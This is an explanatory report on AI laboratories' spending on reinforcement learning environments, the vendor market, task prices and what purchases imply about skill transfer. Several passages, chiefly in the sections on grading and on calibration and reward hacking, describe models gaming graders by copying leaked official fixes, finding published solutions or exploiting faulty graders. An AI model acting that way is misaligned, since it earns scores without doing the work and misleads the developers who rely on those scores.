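# What AI laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning environments shows about transfer

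## Reinforcement learning environments and the meaning of transfer

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method in which a program attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL to train their models to do computer work, such as repairing software or building a spreadsheet. An RL environment is a simulated setting where the model can practise, such as a copy of a code repository or business application, in which it can act and receive the results of its actions.

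The market for reinforcement learning environments has grown quickly. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a press report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in a year. Some observers take such purchases as a sign that laboratories expect little transfer, because a laboratory that thought practice at one kind of work would help with other kinds should not need to buy practice for each. Whether that inference holds depends on how the training works and on what "help with other kinds" means.

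### One training step

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training run for fixing bugs. The run used an existing language model with 72 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and 7,249 tasks from Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

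A task starts with a prompt, here an "issue" describing what is wrong with the software. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds the repository as it stood before the repair. It runs one command at a time, perhaps to list the files or search for a function, and receives the output before running the next. It can also edit the code, and it finishes by submitting its changes. The whole sequence, from prompt to submission, is one rollout.

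The next component is the grader, which in this case is a set of tests. The version in *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, is typical. The grader opens a fresh copy of the repository, applies the model's changes, and restores the protected test files, so the model gains nothing by tampering with them. It returns 1 if every test that the bug had broken now passes and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise.

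A single score is hard to learn from because it doesn't show whether the task was easy or the attempt was good. Golubev and colleagues therefore had the model attempt each problem ten times and compared the results within the group. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of the ten attempts succeed, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempts somewhat more probable and the text of the failures somewhat less so. This method is crude because a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the line that fixed the bug, and only repetition over thousands of problems can separate the two.

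On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of bug fixing, the model's success rate rose from 11% to 39%. About nine percentage points of that gain came from a preliminary stage in which the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts, and the rest came from the loop described above.

Commercial developers run the same loop on a much larger scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour.

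### Why the pass rate matters

If all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The algorithm then can't favor one attempt over another, and the developer has paid for ten rollouts from which the model learns nothing.

Groups of attempts at a task often yield no signal because every attempt gets the same result. If a model passes a task with probability *q*, the chance that all *G* attempts in a group get the same result is *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that a group of eight yields no signal 43% of the time at a 10% pass rate, 66% of the time at a 5% pass rate, and less than 1% of the time at a 50% pass rate. Actual training seems to be similar. In a coding run that *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) analyses, 43.8% of the groups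 of eight had identical pass-or-fail results.

Partial credit reduces the problem because rollouts in a group can receive different scores even if none fully succeeds. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the task vendor Surge AI, scored each rollout by the fraction of requested checks it satisfied, so 3 out of 12 earned 0.25. They gave zero to any rollout that broke something that had worked.

Buyers therefore care about how difficult a task is for their own model. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks become less useful as the model improves. At the start of Reflection's run, the model reliably solved roughly 10% of the competitive programming problems in its training set, and by the end it solved roughly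 70%. A laboratory may buy more coding tasks simply because the old ones have become too easy for its model, so the purchase by itself isn't evidence about whether coding practice helps with anything else.

### What counts as an environment

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task is an instruction to reach a goal in that environment, together with a grader. For example, a copy of Excel is an environment. A task in it could pair the instruction "Create a pivot table showing revenue by region" with a grader that could compare the result with a reference solution.

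Barber and Denain report that one such copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, since preparing a repository is relatively cheap. They also warn that the term "environment" has no settled meaning. Some people in the trade use it for a single container (a packaged, reproducible set of software) with one task inside, and others for a whole collection of containers and tasks. The contrast between office work and code is also an unreliable guide to counting, because Reflection packaged each of its office tasks with its own container image. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, states that the coding model Qwen3-Coder trained across "20,000 parallel environments", which is the number of settings running side by side and not necessarily the number of distinct designs.

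Counting the environments that a laboratory buys can mislead. For example, if one vendor sells five application copies with 300 tasks each and another sells 1,500 repositories with one task each, both have sold 1,500 tasks, but the first has sold five environments and the second 1,500. Anyone who argues from the number of environments should first find out how many tasks each one contains.

The earliest tasks in the current wave hardly needed an environment. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. Barber and Denain describe o1's training problems as mathematics and code with verifiable answers. A mathematics problem needs little more than an answer key. Coding tasks later grew into work on whole repositories, and the people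 Barber and Denain interviewed saw much of the newer growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

Grading is the difficult part here, because no set of tests can establish that a presentation is good. Reflection used a second model as the grader. It opened the finished files, checked calculations and sources, and scored the work against a weighted list of criteria. Work that scored above a threshold earned a reward of 1, and all other work earned 0. The training step is then the same as for a bug fix, but using a model as the grader creates new opportunities for reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high score without doing the intended work.

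### Transfer, narrow and broad

The word "transfer" comes from the psychology of learning. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practicing one activity helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. For language models, transfer means that training on one set of tasks improves performance on tasks outside that set.

The transfer ratio is a model's gain in pass rate on a task left out of training divided by its gain on the task it was trained on. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on one task, and its pass rate rises from 20% to 60% on that task and from 20% to 30% on a second, untrained task. The ratio is then 10/40, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that training improved performance on both tasks equally, and a negative ratio would mean that it made the model worse at the second task.

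The ratio depends on how one measures gains. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the Transferability Index, which divides relative gains instead of percentage points. In the invented example, both tasks start at 20%, so the two methods agree. If the untouched task had gone from 10% to 20%, the simple ratio would still be 0.25, but the relative one would be 0.5, because the pass rate doubled. In the paper, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved on all four tests of other reasoning, but most of the relative gain came from a single planning test on which the original model had scored only 10.7%.

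A test of transfer also requires that the second task be absent from the training data. Reflection removed training examples whose wording overlapped heavily with its evaluation tasks, but acknowledged that this check can miss paraphrases and translations. If a paraphrased test question stayed in the training set, a correct answer to it would look like transfer.

How much transfer a study finds depends mainly on how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Narrow transfer reaches only tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, while broad transfer reaches other applications, formats or occupations. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both with the same small model of 7 billion weights. Training it on the easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised its score by 44 points on the easy tasks and 60.1 on the hard ones,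 a ratio of about 1.4. The hard tasks could gain more because their scores started much lower. Training the model on all of WebShop raised its WebShop score by 57.9 points and its scores in four other environments, including a household simulation and a crafting game, by 4.75 on average, a ratio of about 0.08. Results in those four environments ranged from a gain of 12 points in a simple grid world to a loss of more than 2 in the household simulation.

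The figure of 0.08 may not hold for a large laboratory, because it comes from a small model trained in a single environment. Reflection's run mixed several domains. Its model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a long stretch of reinforcement learning that contained no search tasks. That looks like broad transfer, but an earlier phase of training by example had drawn on all the training domains, so the model had probably already trained on web search.

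Many cases fall in between. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on repository and terminal tasks, then tested it on building complete systems over several hours, with a control program it had not used in training. It solved 5 of 20 projects, up from 1 before the training. The occupation was the same, but the length and format of the work were new. Anyone who calls transfer "weak" or "strong" should say how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

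### Learning on the job

The debate often conflates transfer with the ability to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build environments for web browsing and Excel. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job, "making all this pre-baking pointless", or they will not, in which case human-level AI is not imminent.

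On-the-job learning means that a model already in use acquires a new skill from experience, without another training run by its developer. Transfer concerns how well a model does at an unfamiliar task when it first encounters it. A model can have one without the other. A model with broad transfer but no on-the-job learning might handle an unfamiliar accounting package quite competently on the first day and be no better at it a year later, while one that learns on the job but transfers poorly might be hopeless on the first day and expert after a month. A laboratory that buys an accounting environment may well doubt that its model will learn accounting in use, but that doubt is compatible with a high or a low transfer ratio.

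### From transfer to purchases

Transfer affects how much a developer gains from buying environments to increase coverage, the share of the tasks it cares about that its training environments directly represent. Let *g* be the gain on trained tasks, *r* the transfer ratio and *c* the coverage. If we assume for simplicity that *g* and *r* are the same everywhere, the average gain over all the tasks that matter is *g* × [*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)]. With the invented gain of 40 points and a transfer ratio of 0.25, increasing coverage by ten percentage points raises that average by 3 points. The increase is 1 point at a ratio of 0.75 and zero at a ratio of 1.

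Low transfer makes each further environment more valuable, so there is some basis for inferring from a lab's spending that it is pessimistic about transfer. But a 1-point gain may still be worth buying if environments are cheap or the tasks are lucrative. The ratio may also rise as the training mix becomes more varied, in which case a buyer might want many environments because it expects broad transfer. Outsiders can observe some of the purchases but none of the private estimates of *r* behind them, which leaves open what they can infer from a purchase about the transfer the buyer expects.

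## How much the laboratories spend, and how well the figures are known

The billion-dollar figure for Anthropic comes from a September 2025 article in The Information, a technology news site, about how Anthropic and OpenAI were teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* repeats the figure but reports only that Anthropic's leaders "have discussed spending more than $1 billion" on environments over the next year.

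A sum that managers discuss could be a budget request, an upper limit or an opening position, and they can discuss it without committing to spend it. Some retellings turned the discussion into a plan. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), published the same month, refers to "a reported plan from Anthropic to allocate over $1 billion". That wording makes it easy to treat the money as spent.

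Other public figures measure different things. They come from a company's internal forecasts, signed contracts, vendors' revenue, and estimates by outsiders with contacts in the industry. Published figures for Anthropic's spending on environments alone range from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion.

### Estimates of Anthropic's spending

The lowest figure comes from Wing VC, a firm that invests in the sector. Its article *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026) puts Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year. (Computer use means operating software such as browsers and spreadsheets, as an office worker would.) Wing VC still considered Anthropic the largest buyer among the laboratories, and expected the spending to grow three to five times into 2026. That growth would turn $50 million into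 $150 million to $250 million. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million, less than half of the sum that Anthropic's leaders discussed.

Wing VC gives no source or method for its estimate. But the firm invests in environment start-ups and so has reason to make the market sound large, which makes a low estimate from it more credible than a high one would be. The estimate covers only specialised vendors. Wing VC treats the human experts whom laboratories pay for their knowledge as a separate purchase, and the estimate presumably also excludes work by Anthropic's own engineers. The billion dollars that Anthropic's leaders discussed may have included some of these costs, or Anthropic may have spent less than that.

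Contract sizes offer another way to estimate the total. Barber and Denain interviewed nine people by call, received written answers from nine more, and consulted another four only to check that the findings seemed sensible. Some of the first 18 worked at "neolabs", the industry's term for newer model developers. Barber and Denain conclude that contracts are often worth six to seven figures per quarter. One founder said that seven figures or more per quarter was common, while a neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

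Each of those two amounts comes from one anonymous person. Founders have a reason to mention their largest deals, and a researcher at a small laboratory may never see the contracts a large one signs. Interviews with eighteen people whom the interviewers chose can't establish an average, let alone a market total, but they probably give the right order of magnitude for contract sizes. Buyers and sellers would be unlikely to describe six- and seven-figure contracts if most were worth tens of millions.

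By a rough calculation, contracts of this size add up to far less than $1 billion a year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. If 15 companies each received $1 million a quarter, Anthropic would spend $60 million a year, in line with Wing VC's estimate. At $5 million each, the total would be $300 million. Reaching $1 billion would take almost $17 million per company every quarter. Spending that much would therefore require either much larger contracts than Barber and Denain heard about or heavy buying from the big data firms, whose contracts may be very different from a start-up's.

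### Two forecasts for OpenAI

Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall. The reported budgets for that spending conflict with one another. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million "this year" for acquiring training data, falling later to $200 million per year. It is unclear whether "this year" means 2025 or 2026, and whether the sum includes environments.

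The press has also reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. That budget covers human experts as well as environments. The report is secondhand and deserves little weight on its own. This forecast rises eightfold while the other forecast falls by more than half, so they are very unlikely to describe the same budget. The smaller budget may cover licences for existing text and the larger one the creation of new tasks, but that is a guess.

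If OpenAI outspent Anthropic on data in 2025, either forecast of OpenAI's budget gives some reason to doubt the Anthropic figure. Anthropic would have spent less than $500 million on data of every kind under the lower forecast, and less than $1 billion under the higher one. In both cases it could not have spent a full $1 billion on environments in 2025, though it could have reached that rate in 2026.

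Kourabi and Patel give enough detail to estimate the cost of one purchase by OpenAI, which bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its ChatGPT Agent. Five hundred copies would have cost $10 million. A laboratory can evidently buy many different simulated websites for a small part of any of these budgets.

### Vendors' revenue

What laboratories pay outside suppliers appears as the suppliers' revenue, so sales figures are a useful check on spending. SiliconANGLE (2025) and The Information have reported sales for Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material. The Information (2026) reported in April on Fleet, a start-up that sells copies of office applications. For 2024, before the environment boom, figures are available for two large suppliers of human-labelled data, Scale AI and Surge AI. The Surge figure comes from All Global News'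 *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*, a rewrite of TechCrunch's article. "Annualised" revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year.

| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | more than $1.4 billion | Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge AI | 2024 | about $1.2 billion | All Global News |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100 million, annualised | SiliconANGLE |
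| Mercor | September 2025 | more than $450 million, annualised | SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million in six months | The Information |
| Fleet | Late 2025 | $1 million, annualised | The Information |
| Fleet | Spring 2026 | more than $60 million, annualised | The Information |

The two figures for 2024 add up to about $2.6 billion. They are uncertain because Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualised revenue closer to $1 billion, and some of the money may have come from customers other than AI laboratories. Still, laboratories were probably spending roughly $2 billion a year on human-labelled data (answers that people write or rate) before they bought environments in bulk.

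Barber and Denain report that Mercor, Surge and similar firms, which used to sell mainly labelled data, now sell environments as well. If a laboratory moves $300 million from labelling to environments, its total spending on data stays the same. That shift is weaker evidence of a new belief about transfer than an additional $300 million would be. Vendors' total revenue doesn't show how much of the spending on environments was shifted from labelling and how much was new.

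Mercor's growth also exaggerates the growth of the market because some of its new business probably came from Scale AI. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, several laboratories stopped working with Scale to keep Meta, a competitor, from learning what data they wanted. Mercor's revenue is a gross figure that includes the large share it pays to the experts who do the work.

The newer Mercor figures come from financial documents seen by The Information, so they are more reliable than most figures in this market. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Makers of AI models accounted for about 91% of the half-year total, or roughly $560 million. But Mercor's customers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller laboratories, buy many kinds of expert work, so the share that went to environments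 could be large or small.

Fleet's sales are more direct evidence of spending on environments, since environments are what it sells. Its annualised revenue of "more than $60 million" is its last quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so it took in a little over $15 million in those three months. A single large order could account for much of that. The figure comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of Fleet's talks to raise investment at a valuation of about $750 million. If the figure is right, and if Fleet has only one to three main customers, as Kourabi and Patel say of most environment start-ups, each paid it roughly $5 million to $15 million in the quarter. Contracts may have grown since Barber and Denain's interviews.

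Vendors' sales figures leave out the environments that laboratories build themselves. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" to Barber and Denain, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is setting up its own human-data team to avoid paying vendors' margins. A laboratory's total spending on environments could therefore rise while its payments to vendors fall.

### Company accounts

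Much better financial information about Anthropic became available in the second half of 2026 because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. Its operating costs that year were therefore about $12.65 billion, which is a loose upper limit on its data spending.

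Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 allow a tighter limit. Revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion imply costs of about $16.98 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the cost of compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion. That leaves about $8 billion for everything else, including salaries, marketing, fees to companies that resell Claude, and any data or environments Anthropic bought.

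A budget of $1 billion a year would have accounted for about $500 million over six months, or 6% of that $8 billion. Anthropic could equally have spent that much or a tenth as much. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic counts its purchases as costs straight away. If it treats environments as assets and spreads their cost over several years, six months of costs would include only part of what it paid.

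Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November added a table of contractual obligations. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* gives the total as $895.4 billion, so a billion-dollar commitment would be about 0.1 percent of that.

The limit for OpenAI is looser. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites audited figures obtained by the Financial Times that put the company's 2025 research and development costs at roughly $19 billion. That is many times larger than either of the data forecasts.

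### From dollars to tasks

Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. By comparison, Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub.

The real number of tasks must be lower, even if Anthropic spent the whole billion. Some of the money pays for the environments themselves, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000 before anyone writes a task for it. Exclusive rights and unusually difficult tasks cost extra. Some tasks are also too easy, too hard or too open to reward hacking to be useful.

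Vendors would struggle to produce that many tasks in any case. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required. Another said it was hard to manage experts and check their work, though not especially hard to find them.

Laboratories also pay for the compute to train on the tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, which sells coding environments. At that rate, training on 5 million tasks would cost $12 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire operating costs in 2025. Half a million tasks would cost $1.2 billion, which a company of Anthropic's size could conceivably spend.

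Wing VC's estimate implies far fewer tasks. At the same prices, $50 million would buy between 25,000 and 250,000 tasks before any of these deductions. The lower end is about the size of DeepSeek's set of coding tasks.

### Size and growth

By the first half of 2026, laboratories were paying outside firms well over $1 billion a year for training data of all kinds. Model makers were paying Mercor alone at a rate of about $1.1 billion a year. An unknown part of the total went to environments. Fleet's reported sales suggest at least about $60 million a year, but the true figure is probably several hundred million, because Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment start-ups and the large data firms sell environments too.

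No published figure shows that any single laboratory has spent $1 billion on environments in a year. If Wing VC's estimate is roughly right, $1 billion could be ten or twenty times what Anthropic was paying specialised vendors in 2025. An argument about what Anthropic believes should therefore hold whether the budget is $50 million or $1 billion.

The evidence for growth is stronger. Wing VC expected Anthropic's spending to multiply within a year, and Fleet's reported sales rose about sixtyfold from a very small base. But reporters tend to write about the fastest-growing vendors, and nobody has published comparable figures over time for the whole market. The rapid growth also may not last. Kourabi and Patel point out that a laboratory buys a copied website once and reuses it for later models, so some of the current spending may go toward building an initial stock.

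## Who builds the environments and what the laboratories buy

Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that almost all the companies selling environments had fewer than 20 employees and had raised only a first, "seed" round of investment. These companies compete with large data-labelling firms and with the laboratories' own engineers. Makers of office software sometimes help build environments too, since they know their own products best.

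### Specialist start-ups

Halluminate has nine employees and simulates only financial work. In one task from a benchmark it published in August 2026, a model must revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and notice when a later instruction replaces an earlier one. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that four of the top five closed-source US laboratories (those that keep their models' weights private) are paying customers, and that annualised revenue has passed the "mid-eight figures", presumably around $50 million, or more than $5 million per employee. Both claims come from the chief executive, Jerry Wu, though the investors who put in $30 million probably saw the accounts.

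Other start-ups, including Fleet, copy office software. Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million, in a deal that The Information reports would value it at more than seven times its seed-round valuation. Deeptune, which makes similar products, raised $43 million in March 2026. Mercor bought Deeptune in July for an undisclosed sum, as Lazarus reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026). Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had already invested in Deeptune himself and told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was the main reason.

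Some vendors simulate whole workplaces. Bespoke Labs builds imitation companies with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, and has raised $40 million, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Plato pays professionals in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. It has raised $19 million in total, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mechanize focuses on software engineering.

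Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested their own money in both Halluminate and Bespoke Labs. They may know something about future demand, but personal investments by a few employees are weak evidence of what their employers plan to buy.

Wu expects training data to become more specialised by industry, and his company sells that kind of data. A small firm has good reason to specialise because it has to find experts in a field and check their work, so the existence of finance-only vendors doesn't show that financial skills fail to transfer.

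### Data-labelling firms

Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing can staff a large project quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main attraction was that "they have the guys". Mercor's experts write tasks and scoring criteria, and Deeptune's engineers built the applications in which the tasks run, so Mercor could supply both after acquiring Deeptune.

According to Shao, Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. This is a share of projects, not revenue, but it fits the suspicion that some of the money spent on environments used to be spent on labelling.

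These firms also have far more capital than the start-ups. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports a November funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion. The $750 million Mercor raised is about four times the total that Halluminate, Fleet, Deeptune, Bespoke Labs and Plato had raised or were seeking.

In a talk that Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said that certain frontier laboratories "might buy 50,000 tasks a month" and gave $2,000 as an example of a price per task. At that price, one such customer would pay Mercor $100 million a month, roughly its entire average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. Even at the $2 billion annualised rate that Mercor claims for June, that customer would account for 60% of sales. Either most tasks in these orders cost much less than $2,000, or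 orders of this size are rare.

### In-house teams and software companies

A laboratory that builds its own environments avoids paying a vendor's margin and can keep its training priorities secret. Barber and Denain add that in some fields, such as AI research, the laboratory's own staff are the experts. Smaller developers can also have an advantage in building their own environments. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn records of its customers' work into tasks.

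The worry about secrecy is reasonable. In March 2026 hackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Lazarus reports that it included records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines. Foody claimed that every frontier laboratory had since expanded its business with Mercor, but Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Both statements can be true only if Foody doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory or if Meta has returned as a customer.

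Companies such as Salesforce and Slack know the quirks of their products better than any start-up that copies them. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and to OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. They think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the terms. If the partners do help, a laboratory may be adding to its coverage through deals that don't appear as purchases of environments.

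Google needs partners less because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail. Kourabi and Patel think that when Google trains its models on how people use these products will depend more on internal politics than on technology. Other platform owners are hostile to AI agents. Amazon has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site, which gives laboratories a reason to train their agents on a copy.

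### What the money buys

Besides the copied apps and the tasks, Foody counts a third component, the "world", which is the documents and messages that a real project would have accumulated. Laboratories don't always buy all three together. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, the data consultant Sean Cai, writing as seanzcai, describes buyers that have their own environments and ask vendors only for material made to fit those environments.

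| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 | Barber and Denain, from one interviewee |
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain, from several interviewees |
| Very complex software engineering task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital, quoting Foody |

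Task prices largely follow the cost of expert labour. Foody gives the example of a task that takes ten hours of work by someone paid $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before any profit. The cost of the application matters less when many tasks share it. If 300 tasks use a $300,000 copy of Slack, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website shared by as many tasks adds about $67.

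Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. The premium shows that some buyers care about keeping particular tasks from competitors. They may believe that a competitor couldn't gain the same skill by training on other tasks, which would suggest that transfer is weak. Or they may want to hide what they are working on.

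Laboratories buy environments mainly for reinforcement learning, but also to use as benchmarks. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. Buyers can also save a model's successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this method because running reinforcement learning at scale is hard.

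### How a task is made

Programs can extract coding tasks from the history of real software. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, and expect that laboratories do something similar. The method starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and keeps those that solved a well-described problem and included tests. A language model works out how to install each project. The method then runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix, and accepts the task only if the fix makes every failing test pass without breaking any other. It accepts 21,336 tasks, from fewer than 5% of the pull requests.

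Other programs make more tasks by planting bugs in working code. Both methods need existing code, and private code is especially valuable. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups just for their repositories. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that vendors spend huge sums on companies' code.

Mechanize makes its tasks by hand. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a post on the company's site, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that on a fixed budget, crafting a few tasks gives more variety and stronger reward signals than generating many automatically. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the more expensive, handmade tasks, but it has also described its production process in unusual detail.

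In *What working at Mechanize is like*, a guide for job applicants, Mechanize explains that one engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish. The engineer usually starts with something current models do badly, such as following a project's conventions or asking before settling an ambiguous design question. The engineer then builds a task around that weakness, preferably with several sources of difficulty. New employees tend to underestimate the models, so Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

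The grader combines ordinary tests with written criteria for a judging model. Tests are reliable, but the instructions must spell out every detail for them to work. A judging model is more flexible, though it may give the same work different scores. The engineer spends most of the time running models on the task, reading what they did and repairing the grader. The whole process takes about a week.

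Mechanize also expects an explanation of why models fail each task, to make sure the fault lies with the model. In one bad example, the grader looked for a parameter name that the model could not have known. In another, the instruction was to push the finished work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed the work there, so the grader found nothing and gave it zero.

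This approach is slow and expensive. Mechanize has about 35 people. If 25 of them each finished a task every week, they would produce around 1,250 a year, a small fraction of what SWE-rebench's pipeline extracted. Assuming an engineer costs $300,000 a year, a week's work costs about $6,000, three times the top of the usual price range. At that cost, Mechanize must charge well above that range or sell each task to several buyers.

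Halluminate also starts from observed failures, first testing models on financial work and then building environments for the gaps it finds. When practice at one kind of work carries over to another, the model doesn't fail at the second kind, so nobody has a reason to build a task for it. The tasks that such vendors sell therefore over-represent skills that didn't transfer, and a list of them would make transfer look worse than it is.

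Developers have to invent more for office tasks because there is usually no public record to draw on. For one legal environment, Mercor had lawyers from top firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails and files it would involve. Language models helped fill in the contents, and software loaded the emails and files into copies of Google's office programs. The tasks include questions about the scenario, such as what one company's maximum liability is in a dispute. Foody says that models can produce much of an environment's content, but that experts still have to write most of the tasks because a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes.

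### Calibration and reward hacking

If the buyer's model never succeeds at a new task, the task may be impossible, so vendors sometimes ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Foody's ideal task is one that the model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16 attempts, a pass rate of about 6 to 13%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees were less strict and wanted a minimum of 2 or 3%. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as training proceeds.

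Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. A coding environment, for example, may accidentally include later versions of the software, and a model can then pass the tests by copying the official fix. The model may also find a published solution on the web. Builders have to find and close such loopholes, which one founder said takes "many many iterations".

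The vendor Mercor says it runs the buyer's model on a task ten times, scores the attempts, and has both people and AI systems check whether the better attempts received higher scores. Plato, another vendor, says it grades how a model reached the result, including whether it followed the rules, as well as the result itself. Neither company gives an error rate for its graders.

Some products are evidently poor. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are hastily written with AI and too buggy to be useful. Another interviewee worried about contractors who secretly use language models to do the work they are paid for. Poor quality can look like poor transfer, because learning to exploit one faulty grader is unlikely to help a model do other tasks properly.

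### The mix of domains

Outsiders know only roughly how laboratories divide their purchases among kinds of work. Coding is in the greatest demand, and demand for office work is growing quickly. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other skills. Kourabi and Patel also report more spending on photography, music and design, but give no amounts.

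Anthropic still concentrates on code but has been buying more environments for computer use and biology. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams have driven the purchases. They have mostly bought coding and computer-use environments and are particularly interested in machine learning tasks.

Foody said that laboratories need to cover all the worlds, apps and tasks in the economy. If that is what his customers want, it would be important evidence about how far they expect skills to transfer, but Foody has a commercial interest in the claim because Mercor's market grows with every occupation that a laboratory decides to cover. By contrast, a researcher at a newer developer told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a good collection should be similar to each other and draw on common skills. A buyer with that preference expects practice at one task to help with the next, at least when the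 tasks are similar.

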